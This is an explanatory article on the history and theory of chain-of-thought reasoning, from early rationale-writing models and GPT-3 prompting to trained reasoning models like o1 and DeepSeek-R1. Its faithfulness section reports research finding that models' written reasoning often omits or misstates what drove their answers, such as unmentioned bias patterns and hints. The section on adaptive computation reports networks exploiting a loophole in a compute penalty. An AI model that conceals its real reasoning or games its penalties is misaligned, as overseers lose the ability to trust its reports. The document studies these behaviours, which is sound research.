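# From chain-of-thought prompting to trained reasoning models: how quickly an AI idea reached deployment

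## What is a reasoning model, and why does its history bear on AI forecasts?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The American company OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and published its method along with the model. In January 2022, researchers at Google had already shown that existing language models solve more problems when a user prompts them to write such steps, which the researchers called a chain of thought. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained their models to write these steps without special prompts, mainly through reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. The time between the Google research and these trained models has since become evidence in a dispute about how soon AI could transform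 the economy.

### How a language model is built and used

A language model is a program that predicts text in units called tokens. Each token is a word or a piece of a word, and in English a token averages about three quarters of a word. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this several hundred times to produce a reply of a few paragraphs. The April 2025 primer *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?* notes that the model treats the tokens it has just produced in the same way as the tokens of the user's question. Chain of thought depends on this, because whatever the model writes becomes part of the input for its next prediction.

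The probabilities come from the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of writing and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of R1's outputs, reports that DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, has 671 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but may respond to a question with another question, as if completing a worksheet.

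Developers then train the base model further. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights until the model's output resembles a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with the kind of reply a user would want. Somebody has to write or collect those examples, and in the Google paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues pointed out that good worked solutions are much harder to produce in quantity than plain question-answer pairs.

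Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights. In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few solved examples before the real question, and the model tends to continue in the same pattern. For most of their arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues wrote eight problems with worked solutions and placed the same eight before every new problem. Later in 2022, another group found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone could also produce intermediate steps.

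Reinforcement learning changes the weights but doesn't need example solutions to copy. The model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training shifts the weights so that attempts with high rewards become more probable. The reward can come from human raters, as it did in the training that made ChatGPT usable for conversation, from another model, or from an ordinary program. Programs suit mathematics and coding, where they can compare an answer with the known one or run the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an early version of R1 trained entirely on rewards from such programs. The model earned rewards for correct final answers and for following a set format, but not for the quality of its intermediate steps.

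### One problem answered three ways

Wei and colleagues opened their paper with an arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch, and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? They first gave the model a prompt with one solved example, about tennis balls, that stated only the final answer. The model also gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. They then added the working to the tennis-ball example, changed nothing else, and asked again. This time the model worked through the steps, with 23 − 20 = 3 apples left after lunch and 3 + 6 = 9 after the purchase, and gave the correct answer of 9.

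That chain of thought goes through each step once, without checking it. If the subtraction had been wrong, the addition would have carried the error into the answer. A reasoning model often goes back to check and correct its earlier steps. For the apples problem, its output might read like this invented sample: "The cafeteria uses 20 and then 6, so 26 are gone. Wait, that is more than 23. It bought the 6, so they should be added. 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. Check it the other way round: 23 + 6 = 29, and 29 − 20 = 9. So the answer is 9."

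Real outputs are longer and more repetitive. Marjanović and colleagues compared two models on a problem that asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, multiplied 3 × 2 × 2 to get 12 pages a week, then multiplied by 52 to get 624. R1 also arrived at 624, but its output included a second reading of "twice a week", a recalculation of the weekly total by another method, and a brief consideration of leap years. The checking gained nothing on a problem this easy, but it can change the course of a solution on harder ones. DeepSeek-AI reprinted a passage in which a model still in training is partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when the text breaks off with "Wait, wait" and begins the derivation again from the first line.

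The survey by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Era*, gives this difference a formal definition. It treats a chain of thought as a sequence of steps *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ. In a short chain, three conditions hold:

- the number of steps *k* stays under a small bound;
- each step leads only to the one after it;
- no step occurs twice.

A long chain relaxes all of these limits. It can have far more steps, one step can lead to several approaches, and a later step can return to an earlier one to check or replace it. By this definition, the prompted solution to the apple problem is a short chain, and R1's text about the letters is a long one.

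OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, similarly credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when one fails. Readers cannot inspect o1's raw chain of thought as they can R1's, because OpenAI chose to show users a summary instead.

According to the research group Epoch AI, users can get an ordinary model to behave like a reasoning model only to a limited extent by asking it to write more. Better prompts did improve the reasoning of models such as the original GPT-4, but the returns fell off sharply as the chains of thought grew longer. For this practical reason, a reasoning model is defined by its training, and a model that writes out steps because a user prompts it to does not count as one.

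The terms "thinking" and "reasoning" come from developers, who used them for the text a model writes before its answer, and they remain in use. Marjanović and colleagues also call these passages "thoughts", but note that they do not assume the passages resemble human thought.

### Why forecasters care

Some people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, to be far off, partly because ideas in AI have usually taken decades to become mature technology. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimated that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that finished software takes twenty years or more to spread. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, applied similar reasoning to artificial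 general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. He argued that even if someone soon found the idea missing from today's models, a working system within seven years of that discovery would be extremely unlikely. Those who expect faster progress point to chain of thought, which went from a prompting technique to a trained commercial product in under three years. If delays have shrunk that much, the need for another new idea is a weaker reason to expect a long wait. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, makes a similar argument about new approaches in general. It counts five years from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to ChatGPT, and attributes most of that time to a build-up of computing power that would not have to be repeated. The strength of the chain-of-thought example depends largely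 on whether chain of thought was a new idea at all. Brooks also describes a "gold rush" phase, in which major tweaks to an established technology arrive every six months or so, and a sceptic can count reasoning models among those tweaks.

### Four stages and the main dates

The length of the delay depends on which two events it is measured between. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks, for example, dates chain of thought to 2024, the year o1 was released, and by that date there was almost no delay. Measuring the delay requires separate dates for four stages.

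The first statement of the idea is the earliest public proposal that a model should write intermediate steps on the way to an answer. Wei and colleagues did not claim to have originated it, and cited work from 2017 and 2021 that had trained models to do this. The first convincing demonstration is the one that persuaded other researchers to take up the method, usually considered to be their January 2022 paper. The first trained product is the first model available to customers that its developer had trained to write long chains of thought. This was o1-preview, the early version of o1.

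The last stage, wide use, has no single date. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reasoning models were still "a recent development with uncertain implications" when the first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. The 2026 edition noted that they had become more common, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

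The stages also help in reading the forecasts, since arguments for a long wait often concern different stages. Brooks's ten to twenty years for research cover the first two stages, and the twenty years for software cover the last. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. Those effects would come after wide use, so their forecast is consistent with an idea moving quickly from paper to product.

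The boundaries are softer than the labels suggest. Chen and colleagues stress that long chains of thought developed gradually, with several earlier systems that could explore alternatives or check their own output but did not combine these abilities with long reasoning. The main events were these:

- 2017: Wang Ling and colleagues train a model from scratch to write steps in ordinary language for algebra problems.
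- 2021: Karl Cobbe and colleagues fine-tune an existing language model to write worked solutions. Maxwell Nye and colleagues train models to write intermediate computation on what they call a scratchpad.
- January 2022: Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting.
- March 2022: Eric Zelikman and colleagues publish a method for training a model on its own successful chains of thought.
- May 2022: Takeshi Kojima and colleagues publish the "Let's think step by step" instruction.
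- 12 September 2024: OpenAI announces o1 and releases o1-preview.
- December 2024: DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1, with its weights and a description of its training.
- By April 2025: Anthropic and Google have released reasoning models of their own, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5.

About two years and seven months passed between the demonstration in January 2022 and the first product in September 2024. People often call this two years, which leaves out almost a quarter of the interval. Other start and end points give longer intervals. The same product came about seven years after the 2017 work, and DeepSeek published its recipe three years after the January 2022 paper.

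## Why does writing out steps help a language model?

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, because the text passes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. *Why We Think* (2025), a review of research on chains of thought, estimates this computation at roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Not counting the work of reading the question, a model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 140 billion operations to answer in a single token. If it writes 500 tokens of working first, it performs about 500 times as many, and it can write more for a harder problem.

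The order of those operations matters too. Inside a layer, the network does the calculations for all positions in the text in parallel, so a calculation that needs another's result has to wait for a later layer. After the last layer, the pass ends and the model has to produce a token. Writing down an intermediate result gets round this limit, because the next pass starts at the first layer with that result in its input. A chain of thought therefore lets a model do more serial work (steps that each need the result of the one before) than its layers allow in a single pass. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a longer input makes the computation wider, but only tokens that the model produces and reads back make it deeper.

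### Adding two long numbers

To add 58,467 and 41,533, the school method starts on the right, where 7 + 3 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so you do the same. This repeats in the other three columns, and the total is 100,000. If the first number ended in 6 instead of 7, no column would carry and the total would be 99,999. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last column, through five additions in which each one after the first needs the carry from the one before.

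A model that answers at once has to start with that first digit. With the school method, it would have to do five additions in a row in a single pass, or 200 for two 200-digit numbers. A model that writes a line for each column needs 200 lines for the longer sum, but each line takes only one addition, of two digits and a carry, so the serial work in each pass doesn't grow with the length of the numbers.

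Addition also has a shortcut. In the sum above, the last column adds up to 10, which starts a carry, and every other column adds up to 9, which passes a carry along. A network can check all the columns for these two properties at once and work out every carry in a few stages, whatever the length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that even adding up a long list of long numbers takes only a fixed number of parallel stages. Long addition therefore illustrates serial work well but does not strictly require it. However, training may not find the shortcut. On one task where a perfect parallel solution exists, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the long problems right.

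Some problems have no known shortcut. Suppose a list of instructions repeatedly rearranges five cups, and the question is where each cup ends up. Most theorists believe that no method with a fixed number of stages can answer this for lists of every length. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers were trained on a close relative of this problem, with 60 possible arrangements. Without writing out steps, a two-layer model could follow about the first 8 moves, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. A layer can evidently combine several moves, but the limit for a given depth stayed the same as the lists grew. Four-layer models that wrote down the arrangement after every move were right every time, on lists of up to 128 moves. Models that wrote it down less often did no better than guessing.

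### What the theorems prove

Mathematicians have turned this explanation into theorems by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, with a reasonable number of AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether more than half of their inputs are 1, which makes counting possible. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how much this limit changes when the model can write some number of tokens before answering. Li and colleagues did the same for models with lower numerical precision.

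| Written steps for an input of length *n* | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ (earlier work) | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory | Still only problems in AC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every pattern that a machine with a fixed memory can recognise | Everything that a circuit with about *n* gates can compute |
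| A polynomial number, such as *n*² | Exactly the class P | Exactly P/poly, a class that contains P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual theoretical standard for "manageable." The second row shows that a few extra tokens add little. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that a chain that short would help solve. A chain about as long as the input is enough for the five cups.

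In both proofs, the written tokens serve as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has no tape, but each token it writes can record one step of the machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how the transformer recovers the symbol at the machine's current position. It adds up the recorded movements to find that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote. In the proof by Li and colleagues, each token records the output of one gate in a circuit, so a transformer can evaluate a circuit of *T* gates by writing *T* tokens.

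The theorems rest on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. Their positive results also assume a slightly more general version of a standard normalisation step and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Li and colleagues kept precision fixed and rounded after every operation, which is closer to real hardware, but they allowed a different model for each input length. The advantage of long chains is proven for fixed precision, but for growing precision it depends on the belief that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as an open question in August 2026.

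A larger reservation is that these theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training might never reach that setting. Li and colleagues therefore ran experiments. On the five-cup problem, small transformers without a chain mostly scored about 20%, the level of guessing, while even shallow ones solved it with a chain. As a control, some models received the same intermediate results as training targets but could not write them down and read them back. These models still failed, so the benefit of a chain did not come simply from more detailed training data.

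The theorems concern transformers close to the ones already in use, so longer chains did not require a new network design. Researchers still had to find a way to get models to write useful chains.

### An answer as a sum over chains

A second way of looking at chains of thought comes from statistics. Since each token is a partly random pick, a model could write many different chains for the same question, some more probable than others. If *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *z* a chain, the probability that the model gives the answer *y* is

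P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all possible chains. *Why We Think* calls this the latent-variable view, since the chain is a hidden step between the question and the answer.

The earlier problem about the cafeteria's apples can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose the model correctly subtracts and then adds 60% of the time, after which it answers 9 with probability 0.95. Another 30% of the time, it subtracts the purchased apples instead of adding them, and answers 9 with probability 0.05. The remaining 10% of its chains are muddled, and it answers 9 after half of them. The probability of the right answer is (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.5), or about 64%.

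The formula shows why several different methods can raise accuracy. Worked examples in a prompt make good chains more probable, and so does reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Sampling many chains and comparing their answers estimates the sum over all chains, so the result depends less on any single one. The sum also includes muddled chains that end in the right answer, and a method that rewards only answers will reinforce some of those too. The serial-computation argument is still needed to explain why a good chain makes the right answer more probable.

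### Where the steps help

If chains mainly supply serial computation, they should help most with problems that need a lot of it. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found this pattern in the models of the time. Among 4,642 conference papers, they found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with a chain and 56.1 without.

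Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave a similar result. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but were close to zero on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models turn each mathematics problem into a short Python program and compared three ways of getting an answer from it. On many datasets, answering immediately after writing the program gave only a small part of the benefit of writing out steps. Models did much better when they worked through the program step by step, and usually better still when an ordinary Python interpreter ran it. Most of a chain's value therefore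 came from keeping track of intermediate results, as the serial explanation predicts. However, the study appeared just as o1 did and tested only prompted models, so it cannot show what long, trained chains add on other kinds of question.

More recently, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many co-authors, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. The paper estimated each model's time horizon, the time a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, had found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends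 separate after GPT-4, and the paper attributes most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

Three minutes is a rough figure, because another AI model estimated some of the human times and some of the questions tested recall more than reasoning. It is also likely too low, since reasoning models have little practice at answering without a chain of thought. Still, the trend means that fewer and fewer problems need written steps. This is compatible with a fixed limit on the serial steps in each pass, because human minutes don't measure serial steps. A newer model may have more layers, make better use of them, or know more.

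### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A chain of thought can improve a model's answers without showing how the model reached them. Researchers call a chain faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness by altering chains and checking whether the answer changed. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and sampled 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice question sets.

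In one example, the written steps clearly determined the model's answer. The question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its working to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

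Models often gave the same answer with or without a written chain of thought. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. This makes sense because the model already got 82% to 96% of the science questions right without a chain, but only 28% of the algebra. Larger models also tended to depend on their chains less. On seven of the eight tasks, the chain changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of the one with 175 billion. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave no gain over answering directly, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Rewording the chain did little harm, so the benefit did not come from a code hidden in the phrasing.

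Miles Turpin and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the prompt instead of the chain. In one version of this kind of test, the correct option in every worked example is (A). Lanham and colleagues report that the model's answers followed the bias while its chains gave other reasons and never mentioned the pattern. Later studies planted hints in the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied such a test to open reasoning models. Another language model judged 69.7% of the responses faithful, while a method based partly on keyword matching put the figure at 82.6%. The 13-point gap between the two methods is a reason not to rely on either number. The study also found, by a rough keyword count, that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its chains but in none of its final answers.

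Other experiments cast doubt on whether every step affects the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small changes to the numbers in a chain and asks the model for its answer at that point. It classes steps with almost no effect on the answer as decorative. According to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley used this kind of test and found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect. The essay also reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones without lowering performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati suspects that the tokens work as a prompt that helps the model retrieve something close to the right solution. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing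 Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that calling these tokens "thoughts" misleads researchers and users.

Some of this evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects to a similar experiment in which a tiny model shifted letters along the alphabet. He points out that when a task has one set procedure, the model never needs to drop one approach and try another. The five cups task has the same limitation, so those experiments show that chains of thought can provide serial computation, but not that they do nothing else in a model like R1.

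He and colleagues also tested larger reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They let each model finish its chain, replaced the chain with filler, and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the sentences of the chain lowered accuracy by at most 0.045, seemingly because a finished chain usually states the answer somewhere and the model only has to find it. The large drop therefore shows that the models needed to write a chain to get those answers, but not which steps contributed to them. A large share of the steps in the same chain could still be decorative.

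Experiments with rows of dots also fit this explanation. Quanta Magazine cites a 2024 New York University study in which dots worked as well as a readable chain, apparently contradicting Lanham and colleagues. He and colleagues explain that dots let a model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence, so they can replace a chain only on problems that can be solved in parallel.

The most common reply to the sceptics is that a chain can be useful computation without being a faithful report. The theorems require only that later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. William Merrill, who proved several of them, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees the chain will be meaningful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests are too strict, because a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes responses that had failed the hint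 test, replaces the chain with three dots, and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. Hinted questions may also be a poor sample, because *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that after such a cue, models mostly wrote steps with no real influence on the answer.

Training could widen the gap between how useful a chain is and how faithful it is. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains. When the reward depends on the final answer, as it mostly did for the early version of R1, training favours whatever text leads to correct answers, even if a reader can't follow it.

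## When did the idea first appear?

A reasoning model combines three ideas: it does more computation on harder problems, it does so by writing text, and its developer used rewards to train that writing. These ideas appeared separately, so the origin of chain of thought is hard to date. Between 2016 and 2021, several research groups and some players of a computer game each found part of the combination.

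### A network that learns when to stop

Most neural networks in 2016 did a fixed amount of computation on every input. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016), who worked at Google DeepMind, described a way to vary that amount. Graves pointed out that the length of a problem is a poor guide to the effort needed to solve it. Fermat's most famous conjecture, for example, fit in a margin but took three and a half centuries to prove.

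The method was for recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it normally updates once per item. Adaptive computation time lets it make several updates before moving on. After each update, an extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops updating once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. It then takes a weighted average of the results of all the updates. Each update's weight is its halting number, except that the last update gets whatever weight is left.

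Suppose the halting numbers for one item are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Their sum passes 0.99 at the third update, so the network stops there, and the shares are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The network uses an average because the shares in it can change gradually. Training makes small adjustments to the weights and needs the output to change smoothly in response, but a yes-or-no decision to stop would make the output jump.

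More updates usually mean fewer errors, so without a limit the network would go on for as long as it could. Graves therefore put a price on time. The ponder cost of an item is the number of updates plus the share left for the last one, which in the example is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. Training minimises

error + τ × total ponder cost,

where τ is the price. The number of updates changes only in whole steps, so training cannot lower it gradually, but it can shrink the leftover share by raising the earlier halting numbers. If the second number rises from 0.5 to 0.79, the total reaches 0.99 after two updates and the third drops out.

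Graves had to choose τ, which set the size of the time penalty, by hand, and the results depended heavily on it. Another penalty, based on the expected number of updates, had a loophole. Networks learned to give the first update almost all the weight in the average, run many more updates, and make the last output so large that it dominated the average anyway. This let them use a lot of computation with only a small penalty.

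With the ponder cost as Graves defined it, the method worked well on artificial tasks. In one, a network received up to 64 binary digits at once and had to report whether the number of ones was odd. Networks without the method got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With it, the average error was below 5% when the weight on the ponder cost was 0.03 or less. In the more successful networks, the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the number of digits, and the most efficient networks used about one more update for each extra digit. On a sorting task, the method cut errors from about 12% to 6% but took roughly nine times the computation.

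Adaptive computation time, which lets a network vary how many steps it uses on each input, helped little with ordinary text. Graves trained networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia pages, and they did about as well without it. With it, they used more steps at the spaces between words, and still more at commas and full stops, but not on unpredictable strings such as ID numbers, where extra computation could not help.

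These networks learned from correct answers alone, without being shown intermediate steps. In that respect they resemble the early version of DeepSeek-R1 more than most of the work in between does. Otherwise they had little in common with a reasoning model. Each network learned a single task from scratch, and its extra steps were changes to a list of numbers that no reader could follow.

In 2018, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues used the method in the Universal Transformer, a variant of the transformer. In 2021, Andrea Banino and colleagues proposed PonderNet, another way for a network to learn how long to compute. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) cites both as earlier attempts to vary computation. Its own proposal, the scratchpad, left the network unchanged and had the model write out intermediate steps.

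### Worked solutions in ordinary language

Four years before the scratchpad, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) trained a model to write out its steps in words, which they described in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. They assembled about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with worked solutions, which they called rationales. The model had to write the rationale before giving the letter of the answer. Some earlier systems that explained their decisions, such as image classifiers, justified a choice they had already made. Ling and colleagues argued that a rationale written before the answer more faithfully describes how the model reached it, but later experiments on faithfulness have complicated that claim.

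One of their problems asks for the probability that two cards drawn from a pack of 52 are both kings. The rationale counts the possible pairs of cards (1,326), then the possible pairs of kings (6), and divides to get 1/221. A network of that period was unlikely to produce a number like 1,326 by predicting the next word, so the model wrote a program that printed the rationale. Most instructions printed a single word. Others took numbers from the question or from the text so far, applied one of 22 built-in operations, such as counting the ways to choose 2 cards from 52, and printed or stored the result.

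The training data contained rationales but no programs, so training had to search for programs that would print each rationale. In principle, the probability of a rationale is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that print it, which has the same form as the earlier sum over chains of thought. There are too many such programs to sum over, so Ling and colleagues sampled some, going through the rationale word by word and keeping only the instructions that could lead to the next word with at most one hidden intermediate result. Each word of a rationale needs very few unseen instructions, whereas a program that went straight to the answer would need a long run of them. When the researchers left out the rationales, the search had too little guidance and the model failed to learn the task.

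On 250 test problems with five options each, the model chose the right answer 36.4% of the time. Three more conventional networks, trained on the same rationales, scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, about the same as guessing. In 2017, then, writing out steps helped only when combined with built-in arithmetic, and even then mostly on problems that took one or two operations. In a typical success, the model worked out how many cakes make 120 slices at 10 slices a cake. Ling and colleagues described longer solutions, such as the one for the two kings, as an unsolved problem.

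Their model was a small recurrent network that learned language and algebra together from the problem collection, without starting from a base model. It imitated human-written solutions, received no reward for its own attempts, and had no examples of a solver noticing a mistake and starting again. Still, the paper counts as an early example of the first of the four stages, stating the idea.

### What players found in GPT-3

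In May 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a much larger base model than its predecessors. Given a few solved examples, it could add small numbers but struggled with those longer than three digits. Many people first used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model continues the story after each player input. In its July 2020 post *GPT-3, etc*, the economics blog Marginal Revolution published a reader's email about players who had got the game to write code, translate Chinese and teach pharmacology.

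In April 2026, The Atlantic described a more specific discovery. According to a summary in Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, in July 2020 players on the anonymous forum 4chan asked a character in the game to solve a mathematics problem and explain it step by step. The model reached the right answer while staying in character. One player remarked that it made sense to talk to the software like a person, since it was based on human language. The summary describes the players as among the first people to see a model use a chain of thought.

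The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, includes some early examples. Three are anonymous items from 4chan in 2020, one of them a screenshot of a character doing arithmetic, and two are posts dated 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid. Other people reported similar tricks that year. A user called blixt recommended having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. The title of Brockman's entry includes a score of 69% on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gets about half right.

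Zachary Robertson, now a doctoral student at Stanford, took a related approach in a September 2020 post on what he called amplifying GPT-3. He wanted the model to add up a list of numbers. He asked it a series of questions in AI Dungeon until it suggested a way of splitting the job, then gave the parts to separate sessions. One session picked out the next number and another kept the running total, though the model made mistakes with larger sums. Robertson passed the results between sessions and twice had to ask again when the model failed to answer. Much of the organisation therefore came from him, whereas in a chain of thought the model goes through all the steps in one text. Lara Translate reports that he later remembered little about the post.

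These posts are good evidence of when the idea appeared, but poor evidence of how much it helped. They show that people were asking GPT-3 for its steps by mid-July 2020, and so many independent reports would be hard to explain if nobody had seen any benefit. But players could make the game produce another reply whenever they disliked one, and they had every reason to share only the impressive results. Some readers who copied prompts from that summer got much worse replies. Apart from the score in Brockman's title, the posts contain little measurement. Nobody seems to have tested the model on the same set of problems with and without steps and counted the correct answers, as the Google researchers did later.

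The Atlantic's headline also goes too far in crediting the players with inventing AI reasoning. They did not change the model, and the idea of writing steps before an answer was at least three years old. They found that a suitable request could get GPT-3, a large base model, to work through a problem without the special network and built-in operations that Ling and colleagues had needed.

Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell brought this kind of experimentation into the research literature in 2021 with *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued that a prompt can do more than list solved examples, and suggested wording that gets a model to break a problem into steps before answering. Their paper was mainly an argument about how to write prompts, so there was still no systematic measurement of how much the steps helped.

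### The scratchpad

Nye and colleagues published measurements in November 2021. Nye, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did most of the work while visiting Google Research. To work around the transformer's fixed number of layers, the researchers let the model write any number of intermediate tokens before its answer, on what they called a scratchpad.

For addition, the model wrote out the school method in the scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, it wrote a line for each column, with its digit and carry, and then the answer, 86. The researchers fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved such sums, while models trained to answer directly failed at every size. On numbers with nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, the direct models failed completely and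 the scratchpad models improved steadily with size.

The scratchpad's benefit came largely from letting the model write out steps while answering, rather than from the intermediate results in its training data. Nye and colleagues tested this by taking models that had learned to use a scratchpad and training them further to answer without one. These models did no better than models that had never seen the steps. Li and colleagues later reached the same conclusion with their control experiment on the five cups.

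The other tasks were closer to everyday programming and mathematics. In one, the model evaluated polynomials such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at *x* = 1, writing down the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) before the total of 5. In the other, a model with 137 billion parameters predicted the output of short Python programs. Here the scratchpad contained a trace, which lists each line of the program in the order it runs, with the values of all the variables at that point.

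| Task | How the model learned the format | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning (a smaller model) | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Artificial Python programs | Three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Artificial Python programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Python programs written by people | Fine-tuning on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
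| The same | Adding 17,000 programs written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| The same | Adding two more large datasets | Not tested | 26.6% |

With only 374 tasks to learn from, the model did worse with a scratchpad than with direct answers on programs written by people, at least by the strict measure in the table, which requires the right output for all three of a program's test inputs. The researchers found an easy way to make more training data. They had the model write 80 candidate programs for each training task and ran them through an ordinary Python interpreter, which recorded the traces. Even programs that failed their task were useful, because their traces still correctly recorded what they did. The extra data more than tripled the score with a scratchpad and halved the score without one.

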